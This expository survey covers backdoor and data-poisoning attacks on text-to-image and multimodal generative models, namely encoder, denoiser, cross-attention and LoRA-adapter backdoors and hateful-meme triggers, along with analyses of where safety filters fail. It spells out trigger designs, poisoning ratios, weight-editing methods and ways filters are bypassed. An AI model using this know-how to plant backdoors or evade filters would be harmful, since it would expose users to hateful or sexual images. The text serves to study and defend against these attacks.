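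In the simplest version, $y$ is one fixed description that replaces the whole prompt. In the other version, $y$ is the user's own prompt with one word changed to an attribute the attacker chose, so the picture keeps its subject but turns, for example, black and white. This second version can also use an everyday word as its trigger. Struppek and colleagues made one encoder that added a chosen attribute whenever a prompt mentioned men, and another that replaced politicians' names with those of other people. A user would probably take much longer to notice this slant than an unexpected picture of Rick Astley, because each image still roughly fits its prompt.

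The denoising network receives an encoding that means "Rick Astley" and draws him. Different starting noise therefore gives a different picture of the target, whereas BadDiffusion returns the same stored picture every time. The attacker can target a harmful image by describing it, without having a copy, but the backdoor can't produce anything the denoising network is unable to draw. Struppek and colleagues note that carefully filtering the image model's training data would defeat backdoors aimed at the missing content, but that filtering large datasets without human supervision is difficult.

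### What the tests found

The table compares the clean encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the average of five backdoored ones, each holding one whole-prompt backdoor.

| Measure | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoders |
|---|---|---|
| FID on ordinary prompts | 17.05 | 17.54 |
| Accuracy at labelling photographs | 69.8% | 69.2% |
| Similarity to the clean encoding, ordinary prompts | 1.00 | 0.98 |
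| Similarity to the target's encoding, triggered prompts | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| CLIP score between image and target description | 30.3 | 30.8 |

The photograph test works because the encoder comes from CLIP, which can label a picture by finding the caption that fits it best. For the last row, the clean model received the target description as its prompt. The triggered images therefore fit the attacker's description about as well as if the user had asked for it. The difference between 30.3 and 30.8 means little because the clean figure covers 35 descriptions and the other covers only five.

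The first term of the loss trains the model to respond to ordinary prompts as it did before. Without that term, FID rose to 155 and accuracy at labelling photographs fell to 2%, which any user would notice.

Struppek and colleagues gave no attack success rate because, they argued, an image model's output is too open-ended to score as a simple hit or miss. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) later used an automatic judge to count hits. For one target description on Stable Diffusion 1.5, they found the target in 98% of triggered images.

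A single encoder could hold 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger, and still label photographs almost as well as before. The team also put such an encoder into an image search engine without any changes. When they sent it 32 versions of a query that differed in one character, it returned pictures close to the 32 hidden targets. Someone who tampers with a widely used encoder can thus affect programs that don't generate images.

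The attack doesn't always fully work. Replacing one character in the prompt sometimes left part of the original scene in the picture, and attribute backdoors sometimes failed to change the appearance of celebrities.

A more serious obstacle for the attacker is getting the trigger into someone else's prompt, since nobody types a look-alike letter from another alphabet by accident. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could offer a tool that "improves" prompts, or spread prompts online for others to copy. The victim would then have to use both the attacker's encoder and the attacker's prompt. If the trigger is an everyday word, the victim only has to use the encoder, because they may type the word themselves.

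Homoglyphs are also the easiest triggers to detect, because a program can scan each prompt for characters from an unexpected alphabet. A service with users in many languages couldn't reject all such characters, but it could look for words that mix alphabets. Neither check would detect a trigger that is an emoji, an acronym or an ordinary word.

### Triggers in the denoising network

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) objected in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* that attacking the encoder doesn't change the diffusion process, which limits the attacker's control over the image. The objection is fair for targets that are hard to describe in words, such as the exact pixels of a particular logo. Their attack, BadT2I, leaves the encoder unchanged and trains the denoising network to respond to the trigger.

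Despite the paper's title, slipping bad examples into somebody's dataset isn't enough for BadT2I. The attacker has to control training, as in BadDiffusion, because the method changes the loss. To make dogs turn into cats, for example, the attacker takes pictures of cats, rewrites their captions to say "dog", and adds the trigger. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ then learns to match a frozen clean copy $\hat{\epsilon}$ that sees the true caption:

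$$\big\lVert\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,c_{\text{trigger + dog}}) - \hat{\epsilon}(z_t,\,t,\,c_{\text{cat}})\, \big\rVert^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy, compressed cat picture and each $c$ is an encoded caption. A second term keeps the network's predictions for ordinary captions close to those of the clean copy. The object backdoors needed only 500 captioned pictures.

Zhai and colleagues tested backdoors that made three kinds of change to an image. A small picture stamped in the corner appeared in 88.5% to 98.8% of triggered images, depending on the picture. Swapping one object for another worked in 66% to 73% of cases, and changing the style in 60% to 76%. FID was 12.97 for the clean model and between 12.75 and 13.44 for the backdoored ones. The dog-to-cat backdoor extended beyond the word "dog" to its meaning. A triggered prompt for a puppy produced a kitten, although the backdoor training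 had not used the word "puppy".

BadT2I leaves a trace in the cross-attention layers, where maps can show which regions of the image draw on which token of the prompt. The trigger was an invisible character with no meaning and should have had little to do with any region, but its attention gathered on the stamped patch or on the cat's nose, whiskers and ears. When the target was a style, it spread over the whole picture. Some of the detection methods compared in the section on TNC-Defense look for such patterns.

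The backdoor survived 10,000 further steps of fine-tuning on ordinary captioned pictures, and the stamped patch still came out close to the attacker's original. The backdoor disappeared quickly when the team fine-tuned on normal pictures whose captions carried the trigger in its usual position, which taught the network to ignore the trigger. It faded only gradually when the trigger appeared at random positions. A defender who wants to use this method first has to find out what the trigger is and where it goes.

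### Triggers in the cross-attention weights

*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to plant a backdoor in Stable Diffusion without training. It reports that the attack takes no more than one second, changes 2.2% of the parameters and succeeds up to 100% of the time.

The speed comes from the simple way in which cross-attention reads a prompt. Each layer turns a token's encoding $c$ into a key and a value by multiplying it by two tables of weights, $W_K$ and $W_V$. An attacker who wants the trigger to act like the target therefore needs a new table $W'$ for which

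$$W'\,c_{\text{trigger}} \approx W\,c_{\text{target}}$$

holds for both keys and values. A formula gives the new table directly, so the attacker needs no pictures and no rounds of adjustment, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, explain. Access to the model file is enough. The edit redirects one concept to another and leaves the rest of the scene to the prompt.

The table sets the three attacks side by side.

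| | Rickrolling the Artist | BadT2I | EvilEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part changed | Text encoder | Denoising network | Cross-attention weights |
| What the attacker needs | Encoder file and ordinary sentences | Control of training, captioned pictures | Model file |
| What changes in the image | One attribute, or everything | A patch, an object or the style | One concept |
| Trace | Shifted encodings | Trigger's attention gathers on the target | Unusually uniform attention patterns |

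All three also produce a file that differs from the published original. A user who expects the standard encoder or model can compare the file's checksum (a short code computed from its contents) with the publisher's and reject any mismatch. This check does not work for an openly fine-tuned model, because its weights are supposed to differ.

Triggers made of fixed words tend to produce very similar attention patterns from one image to the next, but these traces aren't inevitable. The attack in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids them by using a meaning as the trigger, so many differently worded descriptions of the same scene activate it. A defender can't find such a trigger by trying out suspicious words one by one.

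Attackers can also plant a backdoor through personalisation, which teaches a model a new subject from a handful of photographs. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Personalization as a Shortcut* that pairing the photographs with the wrong phrase turns that phrase into a trigger. The backdoor was more reliable when the method added a new entry to the encoder's vocabulary than when it retrained the denoising network to give existing words a second meaning.

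Many people modify and share popular models, so one file may contain backdoors from several of them. *Awakening the Hydra* describes how these backdoors interfere with one another and spoil the images, which might warn a user that something is wrong. The paper's method avoids most of that damage. In a test that simulated eight attackers and 500 pairs of concepts, about 95% of triggered attempts still succeeded.

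### Models with several encoders

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one text encoder, but newer models often have more. Stable Diffusion 3 has two from the CLIP family and a third, T5-XXL, which is a much larger language model. The denoising network uses all three encodings together, so a clean encoder might outweigh a corrupted one.

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues tested this by training a backdoored copy of each encoder separately, using Struppek and colleagues' method, and then trying all seven possible combinations of clean and backdoored encoders. The number of encoders an attacker must compromise depends on the target.

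| Target | Smallest sufficient set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | All three encoders | 98% |
| Style | Both CLIP encoders | 100% |
| Action, such as pointing at an animal becoming touching it | Both CLIP encoders | 76% |
| One object | The larger CLIP encoder | 100% |

The whole-picture attack succeeded 70% of the time when only the two CLIP encoders were compromised. For actions, adding the third encoder made no difference. Chen and colleagues think this is because the denoising network itself plays a large part in arranging how figures interact. The whole-picture and style tests used only 50 prompts for each target, but the gap between 70% and 98% is large enough to take seriously.

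Retraining three encoders takes a lot of compute because they contain about 5.6 billion weights. The team's attack, MELT, trains LoRA adapters instead. For the whole-picture attack, the adapters contained 11.4 million weights, about 0.2% of the total, and the target appeared 99% of the time. The adapters for swapping an object contained 0.11% of the total. FID rose only from 24.46 to 25.01 for the whole-picture attack and stayed closer to the clean model's for the others.

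Extra encoders therefore protect a user mainly when the components come from different sources. An attacker who supplies only one corrupted encoder will struggle to replace the whole picture, though swapping one object may be enough to make an image offensive. An attacker who publishes the complete model can easily alter all three encoders.

Newer designs can make some attacks harder. In a test of one object swap, Chen and colleagues found that EvilEdit succeeded 100% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 46% on its larger successor SDXL, which has two text encoders. The success rate of Struppek and colleagues' method fell only from 99% to 98%.

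### When prompts without the trigger go wrong

The first term of the encoder attack's loss is supposed to keep the encoder's output for ordinary prompts unchanged, and the average scores suggest that it does. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, looked more closely at prompts related to the target. They planted a backdoor whose trigger turned pictures black and white, then asked for black-and-white photographs without using the trigger. The backdoored model often produced colour pictures or cartoons instead, which shows that the attack had damaged its response to ordinary requests for the target style.

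Their main measure, the semantic drift score, compares the clean and backdoored encodings of the same prompt $x$:

$$\text{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\big)$$

A score of 0 means the two encodings point in the same direction, and a higher score means the prompt's meaning has shifted. For the black-and-white backdoor, the average drift of related prompts was 9.43 times that of unrelated ones. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor that blurred pictures and 1.50 for one that inserted a dog.

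The second measure is the CLIP score, computed with a clean copy of CLIP. With the black-and-white backdoor, the score fell by up to 0.10 for related prompts, about a third of its usual value, but barely changed for unrelated prompts. For the dog backdoor, "Rickrolling the Artist" found no significant overall difference between related and unrelated prompts, so the visible damage seems to come mainly from style backdoors.

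Chen and Zhu explain the drift with a first-order approximation. Let $\Delta f(x)$ be the change in the encoding of prompt $x$, let $x_0$ be the target phrase and let $\delta$ be a small change in meaning:

$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\,\delta$$

The target phrase's encoding hardly moves, so the first term is small. But training pulls the encodings of many unrelated triggered prompts towards that point, which shifts the encodings around it. The matrix $J$ describes how strongly the change varies between neighbouring phrases. In the measurements, this variation was greater near the target than elsewhere and concentrated in a few directions. Standard tests miss it because they average over thousands of prompts, very few of which are for a black-and-white photograph.

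Some repairs aim to make the trigger behave like an empty prompt. Chen and Zhu argue that such repairs would leave the drift in place, because they change how the encoder represents the trigger but not the surrounding phrases. They suggest realigning the encoder with a clean reference over a wide range of prompts.

The drift score may be of little help in finding an unknown backdoor, because it needs a clean copy of the encoder. A defender who has one can often just compare checksums, or discard the suspect file and use the clean copy. The score could be more useful for a legitimately fine-tuned encoder, where the defender expects some change and wants to know whether it clusters around one concept. Even then, the defender would have to test many concepts, whereas Chen and Zhu knew the target and chose their prompts around it. Harmless training on one style might cause similar clustering.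 Chen and Zhu's harmless comparison model can't rule this out, because it was trained on general captions. They also give no cut-off or false-alarm rate.

A low score wouldn't prove that a model is clean either. Personalisation backdoors that add only a new vocabulary entry did very little damage to prompts without the trigger, and an attack on the denoising network alone leaves the encoder untouched. A user without a clean copy would therefore benefit from trying plain requests for particular styles as well as checking average quality. A model that keeps returning colour images when asked for black and white is suspicious, although bad training could have the same effect.

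### Image models that don't use diffusion

Unified autoregressive models generate images much as a chatbot generates sentences. They represent an image as a sequence of tokens and predict each token from all the previous ones, rather than removing noise. The same model also writes text, so it can draw a picture and then comment on it.

*Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, May 2026) showed that these models can have backdoors too. An everyday adjective in the prompt makes the model include a chosen symbol, logo or activity in the picture. The picture is then part of the input when the model generates text, and it acts as a second trigger for a matching message, such as a link or praise for a brand. A parent using the story company's service could easily type such an adjective.

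One version of the attack needs no access to the model or its training program. The attacker only has to get poisoned examples into the training data, where they made up 1% of the total. Some pair a triggered prompt with an altered picture, and others pair the altered picture with the chosen text. On the JanusPro model, the target appeared in both picture and text in an average of 63.1% of triggered attempts, ranging from 20% to 90% depending on the target. When the attacker controlled training, the average on the Liquid model was 55%. The joint backdoors never activated in tests without the trigger.

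The 1% figure comes from fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 100 of which were planted. To reach the same share of a web-scale dataset of a billion images, an attacker would have to plant ten million. The experiments don't show whether a smaller share would be enough.

The attack relies on the picture to connect the trigger to the attacker's message. When Braun and colleagues tied the message directly to the trigger word instead, joint success on JanusPro fell from 90.3% to 22.7% for the same target. This suggested a defence for developers who control their own training. They can train on each picture and its text in both directions, sometimes generating the picture from the text and sometimes the reverse. The poisoned picture then has two competing texts, the triggered prompt and the attacker's message. On Liquid, this defence cut joint success from 57.2% to 2.4% for one target and to between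 0% and 7.8% across all three. It breaks the connection between picture and message, but a backdoor that affects only the picture can survive it.

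## Hateful memes from ordinary prompts, and why filters miss them

An attacker who makes an ordinary request the trigger avoids the hardest task in *Rickrolling the Artist*, which was getting a look-alike letter into someone else's prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, altered Stable Diffusion 2 so that the prompt "a photo of a cat" produced a hateful meme, a picture that people copy and adapt online to spread contempt for a group.

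### An everyday phrase as the trigger

The attacker poisons the model by fine-tuning it on versions of a meme paired with a harmless caption. The ordinary training loss is enough, whereas BadDiffusion and BadT2I needed a special one. In Wu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker either uploads the altered model to a sharing site or works as a contractor who fine-tunes models for a company. The company then builds an image service on the model, and its customers receive the memes. A poisoned LoRA adapter, as in the MasqLoRA attack, could introduce harmful images into a service in a similar way.

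An everyday trigger phrase, unlike a secret code word, works on people who know nothing about the attack. The attacker can also choose a phrase that members of a particular community are likely to type, so that the people it insults will see the image. Wu and colleagues describe pairing an item of religious dress with a caricature of the people who wear it. To limit misuse, they used "cat" and "dog" in their tests instead of such pairings.

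An attack triggered by an everyday phrase is easy to discover by accident. Anyone trying out a new model might ask for a cat, and one hateful cartoon would be enough to alert them to the problem. A phrase used mostly by one community is safer for the attacker, since a company's testers may never type it. The targeted attack is therefore probably harder to find as well as more harmful.

### Twenty pictures were enough

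The study used four memes: Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that far-right users have adopted; Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature; and two others known as Porky and Sheeeit. For each meme, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on 5, 10, 20 and 50 poisoned pictures and generated 100 images per test. They used BLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers much as CLIP does, to measure the cosine similarity between each generated image and the original meme, then averaged the results.

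Models trained on twenty poisoned pictures produced close likenesses of all four memes, and five pictures were enough for some. With five, the Happy Merchant model reached a similarity of 77%, compared with a maximum of 81% in the main tests. The Pepe the Frog model reached only 53% with five and still drew cats, some realistic and some in a cartoon style.

These percentages are similarity scores, not success rates. A clean model's pictures of cats and its pictures of trucks had an average similarity of about 60%, so a score of 53% is not evidence of resemblance. Nobody from the targeted communities judged the images, so the study measures how closely they resemble a meme, not how people would react to them.

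The wording of the prompt made little difference. The team trained on "a photo of a cat", but "an image of a cat" and "a picture of a cat" worked about as well, with similarities between 80% and 82%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were just as vulnerable as 2.0. The method also worked for sexual content, making the cat prompt produce nude figures. All the prompts named a single subject, though, so the tests don't show how often a longer prompt, such as "a cat asleep on a sofa beside a window", would produce the meme.

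### Damage to related prompts

The simple version of the attack is noticeable because it affects prompts other than the targeted one. After the team poisoned "cat", the prompt "a photo of a dog" also produced pictures resembling the meme, as did prompts for aeroplanes and trucks, to a lesser extent.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the damage spread between concepts that the model treats as similar. To measure this, they had the clean model draw 100 pictures of each concept and averaged the similarity over every pair:

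$$S(a,b) = \frac{1}{100 \times 100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} \cos\big(E(a_i),\,E(b_j)\big)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are pictures of the two concepts and $E$ is the BLIP encoder. The more similar a concept was to the poisoned one, the more its pictures resembled the meme. Trucks were the least similar to cats, but 60% similarity was still enough for the poisoning to affect their pictures. This damage affects prompts close to the trigger, unlike the drift that Chen and Zhu measured, which affected prompts close in meaning to the target.

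The contamination also worsens FID (lower is better), which the team calculated using 2,000 captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The clean model scored 40.4. Twenty poisoned pictures of Happy Merchant raised the score to 91.9, which any company checking quality would notice. In one case, 50 poisoned pictures raised it to 160.

Adding a single clean image to the poisoned set lowered the Happy Merchant score from 91.9 to 49.4. Prompts for dogs, aeroplanes and trucks produced ordinary pictures again, but the cat prompt still produced the meme, with only a slightly weaker likeness. For Porky, the same change gave a score of 40.43, almost identical to the clean model's 40.40. In a variant with only five poisoned pictures, two of the four models scored slightly better than the clean one.

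As with the earlier attacks, a normal average quality score does not show that a model is safe. A company would learn more by inspecting images generated from prompts its customers are likely to type, including phrases specific to the communities it serves. If one animal comes out oddly distorted, the tester should try related animals, because those may be distorted even more.

Fine-tuning a poisoned model for another purpose may not remove the poisoning. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one on ten pictures of a cartoon car. It learned to draw the car, but "a photo of a cat" still produced images with more than 75% similarity to the meme. They recommend fine-tuning on the affected prompt paired with clean pictures, which also worked best against BadT2I. This requires knowing the affected prompt, and a company will often learn that only after a customer complains.

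### How Stable Diffusion's own filter works

An image filter can stop a harmful picture without knowing about the backdoor, but only if it recognises the picture as harmful.

Stable Diffusion came with a filter of this kind, called the Safety Checker, but its makers published no description of how it worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the code. The filter passes each finished image through CLIP, which turns it into a list of numbers $e$. It then compares $e$ with 17 fixed lists $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, each of which stands for an unwanted concept and has its own threshold $\tau_i$. The filter replaces the image with a black square if

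$$\cos(e,\,c_i) > \tau_i$$

for any of the 17. Three further lists stand for concepts that need special care. If an image is close to one of those, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds and becomes stricter.

The filter's makers had released the concepts only as numbers, saying they wanted to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running long lists of candidate terms through CLIP until the numbers matched. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and the other two almost exactly, and all 17 were sexual. The three special concepts described children and triggered stricter thresholds for sexual content. Those thresholds did nothing about violence, so the filter also let through violent images of children.

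Wu and colleagues report that the checker passed Pepe the Frog. It did so because it had no concept for hate, and a cartoon frog does not resemble any of the sexual terms on its list.

Even for sexual images the method is crude. CLIP produces one summary of the whole picture, so a small explicit element in a busy scene may not bring the image close enough to any forbidden concept to trigger the filter. Rando and colleagues suggest checking each part of an image separately. The filter also blocks harmless pictures unpredictably. It rejected 8 of 15 images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or simply "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts.

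### Why hateful pictures are hard to recognise

Filters that cover more categories can still miss many hateful memes. Wu and colleagues cite MHSC, a classifier trained to detect sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images. It was more than 90% accurate on unsafe images in general but only 44% accurate on hateful memes.

Both figures can be true at once because an overall average hides weak categories. If memes made up 5% of a test set, a classifier that judged 93% of the other images correctly would still average about 91%. More fundamentally, memes are hard to classify because their meaning depends on how people have used them, whereas nudity and blood are visible in the picture. Someone who has never come across Happy Merchant may see only an ugly cartoon, and a classifier trained mostly on images that everyone finds unsafe is unlikely to learn the difference.

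More recent tests show the same weakness. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several filters on 39 images that openly showed hate symbols, then on 967 generated scenes in which harmless objects together formed such a symbol, as in an optical illusion. The table gives the share that each filter detected.

| Filter | Symbol shown openly | Symbol hidden in a scene |
|---|---|---|
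| OpenAI's moderation service | 3% | 1.0% |
| Google SafeSearch | 15% | 1.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker | 23% | 3.6% |
| Q16, an open classifier built on CLIP | 85% | 24.5% |

The Safety Checker's 23% amounts to nine images, and these matches were probably accidental because the filter has no concept for hate. The choice of filter matters a great deal when a symbol is in plain view. None of the filters handled hidden symbols well, and neither did general-purpose models that can describe pictures, the best of which found about 10%. Qu and colleagues traced the failures to image encoders that focus on fine detail and miss the larger pattern. Blurring a picture and then increasing its contrast made the hidden symbols easier to detect.

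Safety checks can also miss hateful images that show cartoon animals instead of people. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) took hateful scenes about human groups and had image generators replace the people with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or a popular toy character. Of 4,370 such images, GPT-5.5 identified 73.9% as hateful, Gemini 3.1 Flash 67.7%, Q16 57.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 42.5% and LlavaGuard, a model built for safety checks, 28.0%. The team left two commercial moderation services out of the main test because both had missed all 30 original pictures in one source set, which showed people.

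Chu and colleagues compared matched pairs of images. In one pair, the classifier Q16 gave a hate score of 0.73 to the version with a person and 0.34 to the version with a cat, although the setting and stereotyped features were the same. In the cat version, the parts of the picture that influenced the score had shifted away from the face. This suggests that the classifiers had learned to detect hateful depictions of human faces, though a few selected pairs can't show that this explains every miss.

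The team found two good remedies. In the first, one model describes the picture, another rewrites the description with people in place of the animals, and a third judges the result. This caught 92.7% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 3 of 3,650 harmless ones. Without the rewriting step, it caught 69.2%. The second, a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples, caught 97.2%, but its published scores imply roughly 50 false alarms on the same harmless images.

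Neither remedy is certain to work on the memes in Wu and colleagues' attack. Chu and colleagues chose scenes that would be hateful with people in them, such as degrading treatment of a recognisable group. But Pepe the Frog often appears alone, so replacing him with a man would leave only a picture of a man. For such memes, Wu and colleagues recommend comparing every output with a collection of known examples and adding new ones as they emerge. This filter would be a sensible addition for any company that uses a downloaded model, but it will always lag behind new memes and may block some harmless pictures of frogs.

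### Filters that act before the picture is finished

An image filter can act only after the picture has been generated, which takes time and computing power, so many services check the prompt as well or instead. One of the strongest prompt filters is *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which uses a marker that the text encoder adds to the end of every prompt. The numbers the encoder computes for that marker summarise the whole prompt, and a small trained network classifies them as safe or unsafe. If they are classified as unsafe, SafeGuider searches for words to remove until the remaining prompt is safe but still close to the original meaning, then generates an image from it.

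The next table compares SafeGuider with other filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unsafe prompts are the sexual ones from I2P, a collection of prompts that real users wrote, and the harmless ones are photograph captions.

| Filter | Unsafe prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 91.0% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft Azure's filter | 82.0% | 0.15% |
| Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker | 40.3% | 0.6% |
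| GuardT2I, an open prompt filter | 25.5% | 47.7% |
| SafeGuider | 5.5% | 0.15% |

The 5.5% was SafeGuider's worst result on any attack in the main tests. Its highest false alarm rate was 0.70%, on another set of captions. GuardT2I caught three quarters of the unsafe prompts but also blocked almost half the harmless ones, which shows that a detection rate can be misleading on its own.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Safety Checker, the only image filter in the table. The researchers counted every I2P prompt as unsafe, but these prompts often produce harmless pictures, which an image filter should pass. Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, generated ten images from each prompt with a newer model, Stable Diffusion XL. Only 32% of the I2P images were unsafe, although 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe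 image.

A backdoor reverses the mismatch, producing a harmful picture from a harmless prompt. SafeGuider would have no basis for flagging "a photo of a cat", so its low miss rate is no protection against Wu and colleagues' attack. It might do better against a backdoored text encoder like the one in Rickrolling the Artist, which turns a harmless-looking prompt into the encoding of a harmful one. Qi and colleagues didn't test backdoored models, so this is a guess.

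Other filters check the image while it is being generated. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) pass the denoising network's noise prediction at step 5 of 50 to a small classifier, which can stop generation there. The image still looks like static at that point, but the prediction already reflects what the image will show. The method was 92.5% accurate on average across plainly worded unsafe prompts and prompts disguised to get past filters.

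The classifier's false alarms are a bigger problem. When the team set it to catch 95% of unsafe prompts, it also flagged 16.8% of harmless ones, and 26% when the prompts were plainly worded. For hate, it had 96% accuracy and no false alarms at the same setting, but those results come from only 47 hateful prompts. All the unsafe prompts came from I2P, where users mostly wanted digital art, while the harmless ones were photo captions. The classifier may have learned partly to tell art from photography, in which case it would flag more harmless requests from artists.

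Liu and colleagues' filter, Wukong, makes its decision at step 10, since they had found that a picture takes shape early. When they switched from a prompt for a bloody scene to one for a dog on grass after a single step, the finished image still contained blood. Wukong uses the image model's own cross-attention layers to look for seven unsafe concepts, including hate and violence, in the half-formed picture. It was 94.5% accurate on the team's own dataset, 85.8% on I2P and 92.3% on a third set. Because the labels came from the finished images rather than the prompts, these figures are more relevant to backdoors than SafeGuider's.

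A filter of this type could in principle detect a request for a cat turning into something hateful. But the researchers trained and tested both methods on unaltered models. A poisoned model might produce internal signals unlike those the filter learned from, and a cartoon meme might not resemble the hateful scenes in the filter's training data. Checking the finished picture as well would be safer, because that check doesn't depend on the internal signals of a model that someone else may have altered.

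A filter can also blur the part of an image that looks unsafe instead of blocking the whole image, as *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does. On four sets of sexual prompts, this removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that a detector had found in unfiltered images, compared with 71.2% to 74.7% for Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker. Blurring also reveals less to an attacker, who would know from a refusal that the prompt had failed and might try another. However, the system looks for unsafe regions only if the prompt seems suspicious, so it would not check the meme from a cat prompt.

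### Switching the filter off

Anyone who runs an openly released model can leave out its filter. Qu and colleagues switched off the Safety Checker while building their collection of hateful illusions so that it wouldn't block any. The filter would have stopped only 3% of them.

In Wu and colleagues' scenario, the company has good reason to keep a filter running, and the attacker who supplied the weights can't remove a filter that the company installed. A filter won't stop someone who downloads a model to make hateful or sexual images, because they can remove it. This is one reason for safety fine-tuning methods such as Erased Stable Diffusion.

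## MasqLoRA: harmful images from a downloaded add-on

Poisoning a whole model, as in the hateful-meme attack, affects only people who choose that model over the original. Many others keep the standard model and download LoRA adapters to add a new subject or style. In February 2026, *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues) showed that an adapter alone can carry a backdoor. The attack, MasqLoRA, hides the backdoor in an adapter that otherwise works as described, such as one for drawing cars or imitating ink painting.

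### How adapters reach people

Someone who makes images at home usually starts with a published base model, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL. Adapters come from sharing sites such as Civitai, which specialises in image models, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of all kinds. Hugging Face has about three million models, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026). A popular adapter on Civitai can get hundreds of thousands or millions of downloads.

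When a user loads several adapters, the program adds all their corrections to the base weights $W$:

$$W' = W + s_1B_1A_1 + s_2B_2A_2 + \dots$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength the user chooses for adapter $i$. A single malicious adapter therefore becomes part of the combined model, even if the base model and the other adapters are clean.

A tampered base model is harder to spread than a hostile adapter. The user has to replace a trusted file of several gigabytes with a stranger's version, and comparing checksums exposes the swap. A hostile adapter leaves the base model file unchanged, so that file's checksum still matches, and the adapter usually has no official original to compare it with.

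The difference is one of degree, because many people also download complete models made by strangers. The example in Civitai's developer documentation page *Model versions* is a fine-tuned model of nearly 7 gigabytes, one version of which had been downloaded 215,627 times.

Adapters also make a backdoor easier to hide, because many of them legitimately respond to a special word or phrase. The uploader lists this phrase on the download page so that users know what to type. A backdoor can work in much the same way, but the uploader doesn't list its phrase.

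### Why poisoned examples were not enough

The obvious way to poison an adapter is to train it on both ordinary pictures with accurate captions and target pictures whose captions contain the trigger. Wu and colleagues used little more than this to make a whole model draw memes. But when Lyu and colleagues tried it on adapters, the target appeared in only 5.4% of triggered images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL.

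The MasqLoRA paper attributes the difficulty to the similarity between the trigger and the harmless phrase. In its main example, "car" should produce a car and "cool car" a cat. The text encoder gives the two phrases similar encodings, so the adapter has to produce very different images from almost the same input. Some training examples push its weights towards cars and others towards cats. The adapter has few weights to fit both, and its low-rank corrections suit broad changes better than a sharp exception. Wu and colleagues didn't need such an exception, because they wanted every plain request for a cat to produce the meme.

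MasqLoRA first trains the text encoder's part of the adapter to move the trigger's encoding away from the harmless phrase and towards the target, so that the denoising network receives two clearly different inputs. It also puts extra emphasis on the early denoising steps, when the picture's layout forms. Rickrolling the Artist and MELT, the adapter attack on models with several encoders, also retrained encodings directly. An adapter's small size is therefore probably not much of an obstacle once the attacker does this.

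When the team pushed the separation too far, requests for a plain car also began to produce cats, which an ordinary user would notice.

### Cats, gore and stacked adapters

For the harmless test, Lyu and colleagues built adapters that replaced a car with a cat, a dog or an aeroplane. For each target, they generated 5,000 images with the trigger and 5,000 without. The average attack success rate was 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. In the same comparison, EvilEdit, which changes the base model, reached 98.3% and BadT2I 75.2%. Performance on ordinary prompts fell slightly, with a CLIP score of 31.42 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared with 32.36 for a clean adapter.

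The team then put backdoors for six categories of unsafe content into adapters for six art styles, including oil painting, pixel art and cyberpunk. The table gives each category's success rates across the six styles.

| Category | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 83.0% | 78.2% to 87.0% |
| Nudity | 82.7% | 79.1% to 87.5% |
| Self-harm | 81.8% | 79.4% to 84.1% |
| Deformity | 81.2% | 78.1% to 88.1% |
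| Horror | 80.2% | 75.1% to 85.4% |
| Gore | 79.1% | 75.9% to 82.7% |

Lyu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, to classify whether each image belonged to the target category. "Horror" and "deformity" are more subjective categories than "cat" or "car". Even without a backdoor, image models often draw malformed hands, and a cyberpunk street can look menacing. The researchers report no human check of Gemini's classifications and don't say how often it flagged images from clean style adapters, so the backdoor may not account for every flagged image.

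A second measure gives the results some support. It divides an image's CLIP similarity to the attacker's target by its similarity to the harmless subject, so a value above 1 means the image is more similar to the target. The unsafe images scored between 1.31 and 1.39, while images from the adapters that failed in the car test scored about 0.7.

All these tests used short, fixed prompts, and the attack might succeed less often when a prompt describes a scene in detail. The trigger for the unsafe images was a stock phrase that users often add to prompts. That helps the attack reach people who know nothing about it, but someone is also likely to discover it by accident, as with the cat prompt that produced memes.

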